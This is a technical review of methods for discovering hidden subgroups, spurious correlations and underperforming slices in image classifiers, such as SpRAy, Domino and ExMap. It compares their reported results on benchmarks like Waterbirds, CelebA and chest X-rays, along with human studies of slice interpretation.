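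JTT also depends heavily on its settings. In the published scores that *SAGE* collects, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when the settings are chosen using validation subgroup labels and 40.6% when those labels aren't available. Plain ERM scores 44.6% in the same table, so JTT does worse than ERM without the labels.

Garg and colleagues' own method, neural classification trees, uses the network's mistakes to define new outputs for the classifier. The network starts with one output per class and trains for one to three epochs. Each output then splits into an "easy" branch for the training examples the network got right and a "hard" branch for those it got wrong. The network then trains to predict the branch, and a further round can split every branch again. Any hard branch with fewer than 20 training examples is merged into the matching easy branch. For a new image, the branch with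 the highest score gives the predicted class and a guess at the subgroup, which JTT doesn't provide.

### Violated invariance and held-out mistakes

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) starts with a reference model trained with ERM and keeps it fixed. It gives each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, then adjusts these probabilities until the reference model violates IRM's invariance condition as badly as possible. Garg and colleagues used 10,000 adjustment steps in their tests. Suppose the reference model labels birds purely by background. If one environment contains all the birds on matching backgrounds and the other contains the rest, the model is always right in the first and always wrong in the second. Making its predictions more extreme would reduce the loss in the first environment and increase it in the second, so no single scaling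 of the predictions is best for both. Group DRO or another robust method then trains a new model on the two environments.

If the reference model relies on the core feature rather than the spurious one, as it does on MCOLOR (the counterpart of Colored MNIST), EIIL will find environments in which the core feature looks unstable.

XRM infers environments from mistakes on held-out data instead of training data. Two networks each train on one half of the data and classify the other half, and their confident mistakes on the held-out halves define the environments. A network can memorise a waterbird on land in its own half, but this doesn't help it classify a different waterbird on land in the other half. XRM can therefore find mistakes even when the networks fit their training data perfectly, and it needs no subgroup labels for validation. However, it can't distinguish a minority example from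 a mislabelled one, because both produce confident mistakes.

### Clusters of representations and heatmaps

GEORGE, a clustering-based training method from Sohoni and colleagues, trains a model with ERM and clusters its representations of the training examples. It then trains a second model with group DRO, treating each cluster as a subgroup, and keeps the version with the highest accuracy on its worst validation cluster. GEORGE uses no true subgroup labels at any stage. It assumes that the first model's representation separates examples with different attributes, whether or not the model misclassifies them.

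*SAGE* takes its representations from CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from outside the dataset. It clusters them within each class using affinity propagation, which matches each image to a representative image and doesn't require choosing the number of clusters in advance. It then trains an image generator to imitate each cluster and produce extra training images for the rare ones. SAGE's clusters reflect what distinguishes images in general, which may differ from what the classifier under study relies on.

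Heatmaps reflect the classifier's behaviour more closely. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a network's output score back through its layers. It divides each neuron's share of the score among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until every pixel has a relevance value. These values add up to the original score. If a classifier relies on a copyright tag in the corner of horse photographs, the tag will stand out in the heatmap.

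Looking through thousands of heatmaps is impractical, so spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) groups them.

1. Compute a heatmap h_i for every image i. It can show the relevance of pixels or of neurons in a deeper layer.
2. Link each heatmap to its nearest neighbours, and give each link the weight s_ij = exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), which is larger for more similar heatmaps. The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
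3. Put the weights in a matrix S and each heatmap's total weight in a diagonal matrix D. Compute the eigenvectors of I − D⁻¹S with the k smallest eigenvalues. They give each image k coordinates, in which strongly linked heatmaps lie close together.
4. Cluster the images by these coordinates and inspect the clusters.

ExMap automates the last step. It clusters LRP heatmaps, choosing the number of clusters from the eigenvalues. It then retrains the last layer on data balanced across the clusters, as DFR does with true subgroups.

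### Purity and its baseline

Purity is a common measure of how well clusters match a known attribute. Each cluster gets the attribute value that is most common in it, and purity is the share of all examples that have their cluster's value:

purity = (1/n) Σ_k max_a n_ka

Here n is the number of examples and n_ka is the number in cluster k with attribute value a. Purity is misleading when the attribute is unbalanced. If 95% of the examples share one value, a single cluster containing everything has a purity of 95% without separating anything. Splitting clusters also never lowers purity, which reaches 100% when every example has its own cluster.

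Normalised mutual information (NMI) corrects for the first problem. Mutual information, I(C; A), is the amount by which knowing an example's cluster C reduces the uncertainty about its attribute A. NMI usually divides it by the average of the two uncertainties, H(C) and H(A):

NMI = 2 I(C; A) / [H(C) + H(A)]

It is 1 if the clusters match the attribute exactly and 0 if they are unrelated to it, as when there is only one cluster.

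Suppose an algorithm divides 950 majority and 50 minority examples into two clusters, and the smaller cluster contains 40 minority and 30 majority examples. That cluster captures 80% of the minority, and 57% of its examples are from the minority. Purity is (920 + 40)/1,000 = 96%, only one point higher than if all the examples were in a single cluster, and NMI is 0.42. For hidden subgroups, the two percentages about the minority are more informative than purity or NMI.

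The baseline also depends on which images are used. With one cluster per class, purity for the background is 95% on the Waterbirds training images, but 86% when the balanced validation images are included, as they are in the clustering analysis of *SAGE*. On the CelebA training set, purity for gender is 58%, because people without blond hair divide almost evenly by gender. A purity of 90% would therefore be below the baseline on the Waterbirds training images but well above it on the CelebA training set.

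### What the algorithms recover

Garg and colleagues measured the share of each true subgroup that ended up in each branch of a neural classification tree after the first split. They used Waterbirds, CelebA, two versions of MNIST, and ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which coloured patches appear mostly next to benign lesions. In one version of MNIST, the task is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the training data has few eights. The other version has five classes, each usually shown in its own colour. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

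| Dataset | Subgroup expected in the hard branch | Share there | Subgroup expected in the easy branch | Share there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 82.2 | Landbirds on land | 92.3 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 74.4 | Waterbirds on water | 89.5 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 73.3 | Blond women | 74.2 |
| ISIC | Benign lesions without patches | 47.3 | Benign lesions with patches | 99.7 |
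| MNIST, few eights | Eights | 71.4 | Other digits from 5 to 9 | 86.4 |
| MNIST, five colours | Digits in another class's colour | 83.7 | Digits in their class's colour | 98.7 |

The trees recover most of each rare subgroup. The result for ISIC looks weakest, but benign lesions without patches make up 51.6% of its training images, so they aren't a minority, and many are probably easy to recognise without a patch. A second split scattered the rare subgroups further, and the share of each in hard branches fell to 75.1% for landbirds on water, 60.3% for blond men and 44.7% for eights.

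These shares don't measure how pure the hard branches are. The Waterbirds test set has as many landbirds on water as on land, so even a hard branch that received 7.7% of the landbirds on land would consist mostly of landbirds on water. With the training set's proportions, the same rates would give a hard branch with 151 landbirds on water and up to 269 on land. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that under severe imbalance, even a small rate of misrouting can leave more majority than minority examples in a hard branch. A developer whose test data are as unbalanced as the training data should expect this.

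For GEORGE and ExMap, Garg and colleagues report only the worst-group accuracy of the final classifier. On Waterbirds, GEORGE scored 76.2%, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 90.7% for group DRO with the true subgroups, so the inferred subgroups gave about half the improvement over ERM that the true ones did. On CelebA they gave about a quarter of it (53.7%, compared with 40.3% for ERM and 89.3% for group DRO), and on the five-colour MNIST they gave almost all of it. ExMap scored much higher than GEORGE on Waterbirds (92.5%) and CelebA (84.4%).

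The most informative test in *SAGE* retrains only the last layer of an ERM model, using generated images with the same number from each cluster. On Waterbirds, this gave worst-group accuracies of 84.1% to 88.6%, depending on the number of images per cluster, compared with 73.2% before retraining and 89.7% after retraining on real images balanced by the true subgroups. On MetaShift, the range was 62.6% to 73.4%, compared with 64.2% before retraining and 69.5% with the true subgroups. On CelebA, retraining with the clusters gave 82.6%, compared with 62.8% with the true subgroups. However, that 62.8% is far below the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues obtained, and *SAGE* used a single random subset without the averaging or the ℓ1 penalty of the original method.

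The clusters behind these results don't correspond one to one with the subgroups. Waterbirds has four subgroups, but the sizes of the generated sets imply 39 clusters after SAGE merged near-duplicates. Two of the original clusters seem to show birds on the wrong background, with only 25 training images each. Even if all the images in such a cluster came from one subgroup, they would make up only 14% of the landbirds on water, or 45% of the waterbirds on land. Balancing many small clusters can help a classifier even if no single cluster contains a whole minority subgroup.

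Medical images are a harder test. *Beyond Metadata* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared three partitions of retinal photographs, skin lesion images and chest X-rays against recorded attributes such as age, lesion location or X-ray beam direction. One partition used images alone and another came from ExMap. The third came from the paper's own method, CAPRA, which predicts a list of named attributes from each image and corrects the predicted probabilities using a small set of images with true attribute labels. The table gives the NMI for each partition.

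| Partition | Retinal photographs | Skin lesions | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| ExMap | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| CAPRA | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.43 |

When ExMap grouped retinal photographs and skin lesions without attribute labels, its clusters carried almost no information about the recorded attributes. It did better on chest X-rays, where its clusters agreed with the beam direction in 84.2% of cases, compared with 70.5% for CAPRA. The low scores don't prove that ExMap failed to find what the model relied on, since the model may have relied on something nobody recorded.

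Li and colleagues also report purities, including 0.81 for CAPRA and 0.08 for ExMap on the retinal photographs, but these are hard to interpret, so NMI is the safer guide here. Purity as defined above can't fall below one divided by the number of attribute values, so 0.08 would require at least a dozen values. The true attribute labels have a purity of 0.98 in the same comparison, although their NMI is 1.00 and a perfect match should have a purity of 1.

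CAPRA's advantage is also unsurprising, because it is given the attributes to look for and examples of each. On the retinal photographs, labelling 2% to 5% of the data gave most of the benefit from calibration, so a modest amount of labelling can help a lot. But like schema completion, CAPRA doesn't detect attributes that aren't on the list.

### A reproduction with ten images per subgroup

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) provide the most thorough direct test of a grouping algorithm. They wanted to know whether correction methods such as DFR and group DRO work when data are scarce and the subgroups are unlabelled, so they tried to obtain the labels with SpRAy.

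The experiments used five image datasets. In the synthetic dataset Squares, the class depends on the brightness of a small square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. Two of the datasets come from CelebA. In one, the task is to detect smiles, and an added watermark is usually more opaque on smiling faces. In the other, the task is to detect blond hair, and the spurious attribute is gender. Camelyon17 contains microscope images of tissue with or without breast cancer, and the images from its two hospitals have different colour casts. Follicles contains images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, and the size of a follicle correlates naturally with its stage.

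Each dataset except Follicles had 1,000 images for training and validation and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, the attribute agreed with the label in 98% of each class, leaving ten minority images per class. In the asymmetric version, one class was evenly divided and only the other had a ten-image minority. Delzer and Bender trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on each. The networks learned the spurious attributes. Accuracy on the worst subgroup of the test set was 1.8% for symmetric Squares and 7.3% for symmetric CelebA smiles. These conditions favoured heatmaps in one respect, because there was a strong shortcut to find.

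Automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. Delzer and Bender tried k-means and three other clustering algorithms on SpRAy's coordinates. Only DBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions, occasionally produced acceptable groups. They therefore plotted the coordinates in two dimensions and drew the clusters by hand. The table gives the results for the minority subgroups of ten images. The last two columns are calculated from the group sizes and accuracies they report.

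| Dataset and version | Class | Images that SpRAy put in the minority | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | Bright square | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA smiles, symmetric | Not smiling | 30 | 6 |
| CelebA smiles, symmetric | Smiling | 12 | 7 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | Cancer | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer | 11 | 9 |

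The researchers found no usable labels for asymmetric CelebA smiles or either version of CelebA hair colour. In symmetric Camelyon17, they could separate the hospitals only among the cancer images. On Follicles, SpRAy's labels were correct for 63% of the images it labelled as small growing follicles and 76% of those it labelled as large primordial follicles.

The worst figure, 20% for people who aren't smiling, means that only 6 of the 30 images in the supposed minority belonged there. Those 6 were among 10 true minority images, so an expert looking through the 30 would still see far more of them than in a random sample. But as labels for a training algorithm, SpRAy's clusters are worse than none, because they gave the right attribute value to 472 of the 500 people not smiling (94.4%), while assigning everyone to the majority would have been right for 98%. Purity doesn't reveal this problem.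 Majority images are the most common in both clusters, so purity is 98%, the same as with a single cluster. The NMI is only 0.13.

Even these results probably overstate what a developer could achieve. Delzer and Bender knew which attribute they were looking for and could check their clusters against the true labels. They also had to search over many settings, the most important being the layer from which they took the heatmaps. A middle layer worked best for Squares, while the last layers usually worked best for the more complex images. The heatmaps' appearance did not reliably predict the quality of the clusters, since some that looked easy to interpret on CelebA led to poor clusters and some that looked poor on Squares led to good ones. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without prior knowledge of the attribute could repeat the results.

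Replacing the true labels with SpRAy's usually made the correction methods less effective. On Follicles, the mean of the four subgroup accuracies fell from 82.7% to 76.1% for DFR and from 79.2% to 73.5% for group DRO. RR-ClArC, which penalises a network for responding to the attribute's direction in its representation, fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. But some results improved with the worse labels. For example, group DRO rose from 56.3% to 59.6% on symmetric CelebA smiles.

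Such reversals are largely a problem of model selection, where grouping errors can do more harm than in training. Outside Follicles, each minority subgroup had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one wrong label could change which model looked best. With SpRAy's labels on symmetric CelebA smiles, one of the 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC models would have done about as well on the test set as the model chosen with true labels, but the mislabelled validation images led to another being selected.

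CFKD, a correction method that Bender helped to develop, had the highest mean subgroup accuracy on six of the study's nine dataset versions and requires no subgroup labels. It alters images until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. In these experiments, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about what is possible without any outside knowledge, although an expert who can recognise the class could act as the teacher.

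ExMap's 92.5% on Waterbirds can be consistent with the failure of automatic clustering, even though both methods cluster LRP heatmaps. Waterbirds has 240 minority training images, and its network starts from pretrained weights. ExMap's figure is also the accuracy of a retrained classifier, which can benefit from clusters that are only roughly balanced by background, while Delzer and Bender checked the label of every image. Their study shows that SpRAy is unreliable with ten images per minority subgroup, but not how it would do with several hundred.

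### Why grouping fails

Delzer and Bender suspect that the extreme difference in group sizes makes the clustering algorithms fail. For k-means, a calculation supports this. Suppose 500 images form two round, normally distributed clouds, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction and a distance D between their centres. With two clusters, k-means minimises the sum of squared distances from the points to their cluster's centre. If the clouds contain 490 and 10 images, separating them reduces the total by 490 × 10/500 × D² = 9.8D². Splitting the images into equal halves along an unrelated direction reduces it by about 500 × 2/π ≈ 318. The correct split is better only if D exceeds about 5.7 standard deviations. With 250 images in each cloud, the correct split reduces the total by 125D², so D needs to exceed only about 1.6 standard deviations. When the groups are very unequal, k-means will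 therefore often divide the majority in two and leave the minority inside one of the halves.

Imbalance alone can't explain the errors. The healthy-tissue class of asymmetric Camelyon17 is evenly divided, yet only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two groups had the right label, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. SpRAy did better on the ten-image minority of the dataset's cancer class. Delzer and Bender point out that the colour cast is often subtle. The watermark is similarly hard to separate because its opacity varies continuously. Their plots often showed a gradual transition from one value to the other, so any boundary through it will put some images on the wrong side.

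Label errors predictably harm methods that infer subgroups from a model's mistakes. Suppose the first model follows the attribute perfectly on the earlier 1,000 examples with 95% agreement, but 10% of the labels in every subgroup are wrong. The error set then contains 45 correctly labelled minority examples and 95 mislabelled majority ones. The minority's share is again 32%, the same as if the labels were right and the model departed from the attribute 10% of the time. A developer couldn't tell from the error set alone which had happened.

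Methods that group examples by a model's mistakes also fail when the minority is easy to classify. On the MNIST version with few eights, ERM reaches 93.9% accuracy on the worst subgroup. The first model therefore classifies many eights correctly, and some of them end up in the easy branch of Garg and colleagues' trees. This failure is less serious than the others because a subgroup that the model handles well needs no correction.

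Clusters can also form around differences unrelated to a shortcut. *SAGE* warns that some of its small clusters may reflect pose or lighting. Differences of this kind may explain why k-means failed on the limb X-rays in MURA.

Accuracy is hardest to judge when a dataset has several possible spurious attributes. In Camelyon17, a few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, these images all happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped them together instead of separating the hospitals by colour. In the CelebA hair-colour task, its clusters often followed the colour of the background rather than gender. Both results are failures when measured against the intended attribute, but SpRAy may have found real shortcuts that Delzer and Bender hadn't planned. The black bar correlated perfectly with the label in that sample, and the background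 may have correlated with it too. Delzer and Bender couldn't check because they had no labels for these attributes.

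## Can people identify an unknown attribute from error clusters or explanations?

SpRAy grouped similar images in Camelyon17, and Delzer and Bender saw that they shared an unplanned attribute, the black bar. Slice discovery turns these two steps into a general procedure. An algorithm proposes slices, which are sets of held-out examples that share some property and on which the model errs more than usual. A person then looks at each slice and describes the property. The result is a hypothesis, such as "the model misses stop signs in snow", that a developer can test and act on.

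### Slice discovery as a formal task

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task as follows. The input is a trained classifier and a set of labelled examples from outside its training data. The output is a list of slicing functions ψ_1, …, ψ_k. Each takes an example and its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier underperforms on a true slice S if

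accuracy(S) < accuracy(all other examples) − ε

where ε is a margin, ten percentage points in their experiments. The algorithm succeeds if, for every such S, at least one slicing function satisfies

P(example is in S | ψ_j = 1) > β

for a chosen threshold β. This criterion requires precision but not completeness. A function that picked out ten undrained pneumothoraces and missed 500 others would satisfy it. Ten clear examples may be enough for a person to name the attribute, but they are not enough to estimate the model's accuracy without it.

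Their algorithm, also called Domino, has three steps.

1. **Embed.** A pretrained model such as CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors, and gives a picture and a fitting phrase similar ones.
2. **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the examples into clusters by their vectors, their true labels and the classifier's predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the vectors in each slice and subtracts the average vector of the slice's most common class. It returns the phrase, out of thousands of candidates, whose vector has the largest dot product with the difference. Without the subtraction, a slice of bird photographs would probably get the description "bird".

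The mixture model maximises

Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) · P(z_i | j) · P(y_i | j)^γ · P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

Here z_i is the vector of example i, y_i is its label and ŷ_i is the classifier's prediction. Each cluster j has its own share of the examples, normal distribution of vectors, and frequencies of labels and predictions. If γ is zero, the clustering uses only appearance. A higher γ favours clusters that contain a single type of error. Suppose two clusters differ only in that the classifier predicts "bird" for 90% of one and 10% of the other. An image predicted to be a bird is then 9 times as likely to belong to the first cluster as to the second if γ is 1, and 9^10 (about 3.5 billion) times as likely if γ is 10.

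### How many planted slices do algorithms recover?

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases with known answers from natural images, chest X-rays and EEG recordings. For each case, they chose a slice using existing annotations and introduced a likely cause of classifier errors on it. Rare slices make up 1% to 10% of their class. Noisy-label slices have wrong labels for 1% to 30% of their examples. Correlation slices come from a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 between the label and another variable. If both variables are evenly split, a correlation of 0.8 means they agree in 90% of examples, so even the strongest correlation is weaker than the one in Waterbirds.

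Some of the classifiers were real networks, and others were simulations that made extra errors on the planted slice and random errors elsewhere. The simulations avoid a problem with real networks, which may also fail on a coherent group that nobody planted. An algorithm that found this group would get no credit for it.

Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, about 12 percentage points more than the best earlier method. On natural images, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. The name was among the top ten phrases in about half of cases.

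The results for correlation slices are the most relevant to spurious attributes. On these slices in natural images, a trivial baseline that groups examples only by true and predicted label beat Domino's mixture model. This makes sense, because a classifier that relies heavily on the attribute makes most of its errors in the minority subgroups. CLIP's advantage over the classifier's own representation, which GEORGE clusters, was also much smaller on correlation slices, probably because a classifier has to represent an attribute to use it.

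In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) reran several algorithms on this benchmark. The table shows the percentage of each algorithm's ten top-ranked examples that belonged to the planted slice.

| Algorithm | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
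| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

Yu and colleagues' own algorithm, MCSD, links each example to its nearest neighbours and searches for a set with high loss and many links between its members. They also propose the average number of links per member as a measure of coherence that requires no slice labels. On this measure, the four algorithms ranked in the same order as in the table for rare and noisy-label slices, but Domino and Spotlight swapped places for correlation slices. MCSD's high score means little because the algorithm maximises this measure directly.

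### Do people draw correct conclusions from slices?

Even a perfect slice is useful only if people understand it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people understand slices, using 15 computer science students with some background in machine learning. The model was a ResNet-18 that detected objects in everyday photographs, and its errors arose naturally. Domino and PlaneSpot each supplied four slices for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli). The baseline for each object was four random samples of photographs in which the model had missed it.

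Each student saw 12 slices without knowing where they came from. For each slice, the student looked at up to 20 images, wrote a description of a group on which the model underperforms, marked the images that matched it, and rated how hard the description was to write.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the hypotheses on other images. They used CLIP to find likely matches in the dataset and confirmed up to 40 of them by eye. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. Of the hypotheses from Domino's slices, 73% were correct, compared with 49% from PlaneSpot's and 35% from random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant.

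Since every photograph contained the object, the random errors were the model's false negatives. This grouping outperformed Domino on planted correlations but did much worse here. The natural errors probably had several causes, which a random sample mixes together. Still, about a third of the hypotheses from random errors were correct, so a developer with no special tools can learn something by looking at mistakes.

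The percentages are rough. Each method had only 20 slices, all from one model, and three students described each slice, so their answers weren't independent. Johnson and colleagues also had to drop 44 of the 180 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching images for each, which excludes the rarest groups. They estimated general accuracy from the 100 images that CLIP ranked as most typical of each object. If typical images are easier, this makes every hypothesis look more correct than it is, although it should affect all three conditions.

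People also disagreed about what they saw. All three students gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as one showing broccoli on pizza, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

### The completeness problem

Even an entirely coherent slice can lead people to a false conclusion. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, the number of images that fit a hypothesis was almost uncorrelated with whether the hypothesis was correct (correlation 0.06). Of the hypotheses that fit at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all slices from the two algorithms.

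An algorithm that looks for errors can select the failures within a group and leave out the successes. Suppose 1,000 photographs contain a train and the model finds 70% of the trains. Snow appears in 200 of the photographs, and the model finds 70% of those trains too, so it misses 60. An algorithm could return 20 of these 60 photographs as a slice. Every photograph in the slice shows snow and every prediction is wrong, but the hypothesis that the model does worse in snow is false. The slice leaves out the 140 snowy photographs in which the model found the train.

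Johnson and colleagues suspect that this happens because the algorithms are designed to return subsets with many errors. A stronger preference for errors makes the problem worse, because the viewer then sees fewer correct predictions that could cast doubt on the description. The remedy is to measure accuracy on other images that fit the description, including ones that the model gets right. Several students asked for this option. Johnson and colleagues also suggest showing people counterexamples to their hypotheses, since most tools retrieve more images like the ones that prompted the hypothesis.

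### Slices in chest X-rays and skin lesions

Slice discovery has found at least one plausible shortcut that no one had listed in advance. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) tried to explain why chest X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women. They clustered images with and without a disease separately, using the classifier's representation. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of disease and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 otherwise.

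For pneumothorax, the best and worst slices differed in how many patients had chest drains. According to the paper's text, drains were more common than average in the worst slice of patients with the disease and less common in the worst slice of patients without it. If the model were treating drains as a sign of pneumothorax, the pattern would be the opposite, so this is probably a wording error. The model's predicted probabilities do fit such a shortcut, since they were higher for patients with drains in both datasets, for both sexes, and with or without pneumothorax.

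Among CheXpert patients without pneumothorax, 23.0% of the men and 14.7% of the women had a drain. Olesen and colleagues found that AUC differed significantly between the sexes on test sets with these proportions, but not on test sets where drains were equally common in both sexes. They conclude that the drain shortcut causes much of the gap, although they note that men and women also differed in other conditions.

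The drains were already known from earlier work, but the finding for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, was new. While looking through the best and worst slices, Olesen and colleagues noticed heart monitor cables. They labelled 100 images from each slice. Among patients without atelectasis, cables appeared in 95% of the worst slice and 10% of the best. Among patients with atelectasis, they appeared in 50% of the worst slice and 99% of the best. The pattern reverses with the diagnosis, as expected if cables raise the predicted probability of disease.

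This is the strongest evidence against doubts about slice discovery, because it led people to an attribute that nobody had recorded, and they had to label only a few hundred images to check it. But they labelled images only from the extreme slices, so the model's accuracy on all patients with cables remains unknown. Cables may also be correlated with something else the model uses, such as the position in which monitored patients lie.

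Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, addressed the scoring of discovered subgroups when no true ones are available. They used Domino without the true labels, so that it could also process unlabelled images after deployment, and always formed 15 subgroups. One of their two scores is the performance gap, the accuracy of the best subgroup minus that of the worst. The other is average purity:

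AP = (1/|A|) Σ_a max_s n_sa / (n_s + c)

For each value a of the recorded attributes, the formula takes the subgroup s in which a is the majority and most concentrated. Here n_s is the size of the subgroup, n_sa is the number of its members with value a, and the constant c lowers the score of small subgroups. Because only the best subgroup for each value counts, two pure subgroups are enough for a high score when there are two attribute values, even if the other 13 are mixed.

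They first planted two artefacts in chest X-rays, a hospital tag and a set of bright vertical lines, and treated the tag as hidden. The purest discovered subgroups had accuracies close to those of the true subgroups, while comparing X-rays by bright lines alone missed the larger gaps. On unaltered X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, some discovered subgroups had accuracies below 60%, while most were around 90%. Dividing patients by sex, age or ethnicity revealed no group with accuracy that low.

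Sampling error can't explain a 30-point gap. With 22,281 test images in 15 equal subgroups and a true accuracy of 90% in each, chance alone would produce a gap of about three points. However, Bissoto and colleagues set γ to 10 for X-rays and 50 for skin lesions, so the subgroups depended strongly on the classifier's predictions. In their most extreme result, a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions had 5% accuracy. About 700 of the 738 predictions were wrong, so the model must have called at least 680 benign lesions malignant. When malignant lesions are scarce, almost any group of lesions that a model calls malignant will have very low accuracy. The discovered subgroups corresponded closely to visual features such as lesion colour, but a comparison with groups formed from predictions alone would show how much of the gap the images explain.

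### Can explanations reveal a planted signal?

Another approach is to examine what the model used for a single prediction, most often with a heatmap like those that SpRAy clusters. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether such explanations can reveal an attribute that the user doesn't already suspect.

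The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. They added a signal, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the training images of one class only. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as spurious if more than 85% of its predictions switched to the signal's class. For a network to count as normal, fewer than 10% could switch for any signal and class.

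They then made three comparisons.

- **Known signal detection** compares a spurious network's heatmap of an image containing the signal with an ideal heatmap that marks the signal alone. A high similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the heatmaps of a spurious and a normal network on images without the signal. A high similarity is bad, because a user who sees only such images gets no warning.
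- **False alarm** compares the two networks on images with the signal. A high similarity is again bad. A variant compares the normal network's heatmap with the ideal one.

SSIM, the similarity measure, is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the results for the hospital tag with the simplest type of heatmap, which shows how much a small change in each pixel changes the output.

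| Comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| False alarm | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| False alarm, against the ideal heatmap | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

The heatmaps marked the tag when it was present, but they often marked it for normal networks too. On dog breeds, the normal network's heatmap was closer to the ideal than the spurious network's (0.76 against 0.71). A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it. All the heatmap methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when it was in the image.

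Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the cause-for-concern scores that heatmaps don't reveal a signal that is absent from the image. The scores alone don't establish this, since values below 0.4 mean the two heatmaps looked quite different. However, two networks can produce different heatmaps for many reasons, and a developer rarely has a normal network for comparison.

A heatmap for an image without a tag can fail to show that a network relies on tags. Many units in a network output max(0, b), where b is a weighted sum of their inputs. On an image without a tag, a unit that responds to tags will usually have a negative b and output zero. A small change to the pixels leaves the output at zero, so the unit adds nothing to the heatmap, even if it would strongly affect the prediction when a tag is present. If 1% of images contain the tag, a developer who looks at heatmaps for 50 random images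 has about a 60% chance of seeing no image with a tag.

They also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. TCAV rarely gave false alarms, but it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes only if the user thought to test for them. They also tested influence functions, which rank the training images that most affected a prediction. For a spurious network, images with the signal ranked higher, but only if the user started from an image that contained it.

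Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Half of the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, the median rating of models that relied on spurious signals was 3 with any type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone, so explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. With a warning, only TCAV led people to reject the models, with a median rating of 2, while the median stayed at 3 for heatmaps and influence functions.

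Defenders of heatmaps can point out that real shortcuts are often easy to see. Most pneumothorax cases in CXR14 had a drain, so anyone who looked at heatmaps of correctly detected cases would have seen many drains. Methods such as SpRAy also compare heatmaps across the whole dataset, which makes a rare signal harder to miss. The participants judged whether a model was reliable, which is not quite the same as finding out what is wrong with it, and a radiologist who audits errors has knowledge that the participants lacked. These arguments are strongest for visible objects in a fixed place and much weaker for blur.

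### What language-guided methods add

Newer methods use language models to propose and check attributes. *LADDER* (2024) computes the difference between the average representations of correctly classified and misclassified images in a class. According to the summary in *CASPER* (2026), LADDER then retrieves the sentences that best match this difference, and a language model turns them into hypotheses about what the classifier relies on. Images without the proposed attribute form the candidate slice. LADDER recovered known slices better than competing methods, especially in medical images.

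Such a procedure can suggest an attribute that no one has listed, but its hypotheses, even when fluent, can be as wrong as a student's. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a test. A language model proposes conditions under which an object detector might fail, such as "bicycle at night", and a vision-language model scores how well each object fits the condition. The method keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more frequent as the fit improves. Because the test includes objects that the detector found, it reduces the completeness problem. The test isn't strict, however, because it uses the steepest trend among many overlapping sets of objects, and some of these will show a steep trend by chance.

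On a benchmark of expert-defined failures, an average of 7.3 of GH-ESD's ten top-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, compared with 6.3 for the best competitor. The benchmark is easier than practice in one respect, because Zhang and colleagues removed unrelated errors by replacing the detectors' predictions outside the defined slices with correct answers.

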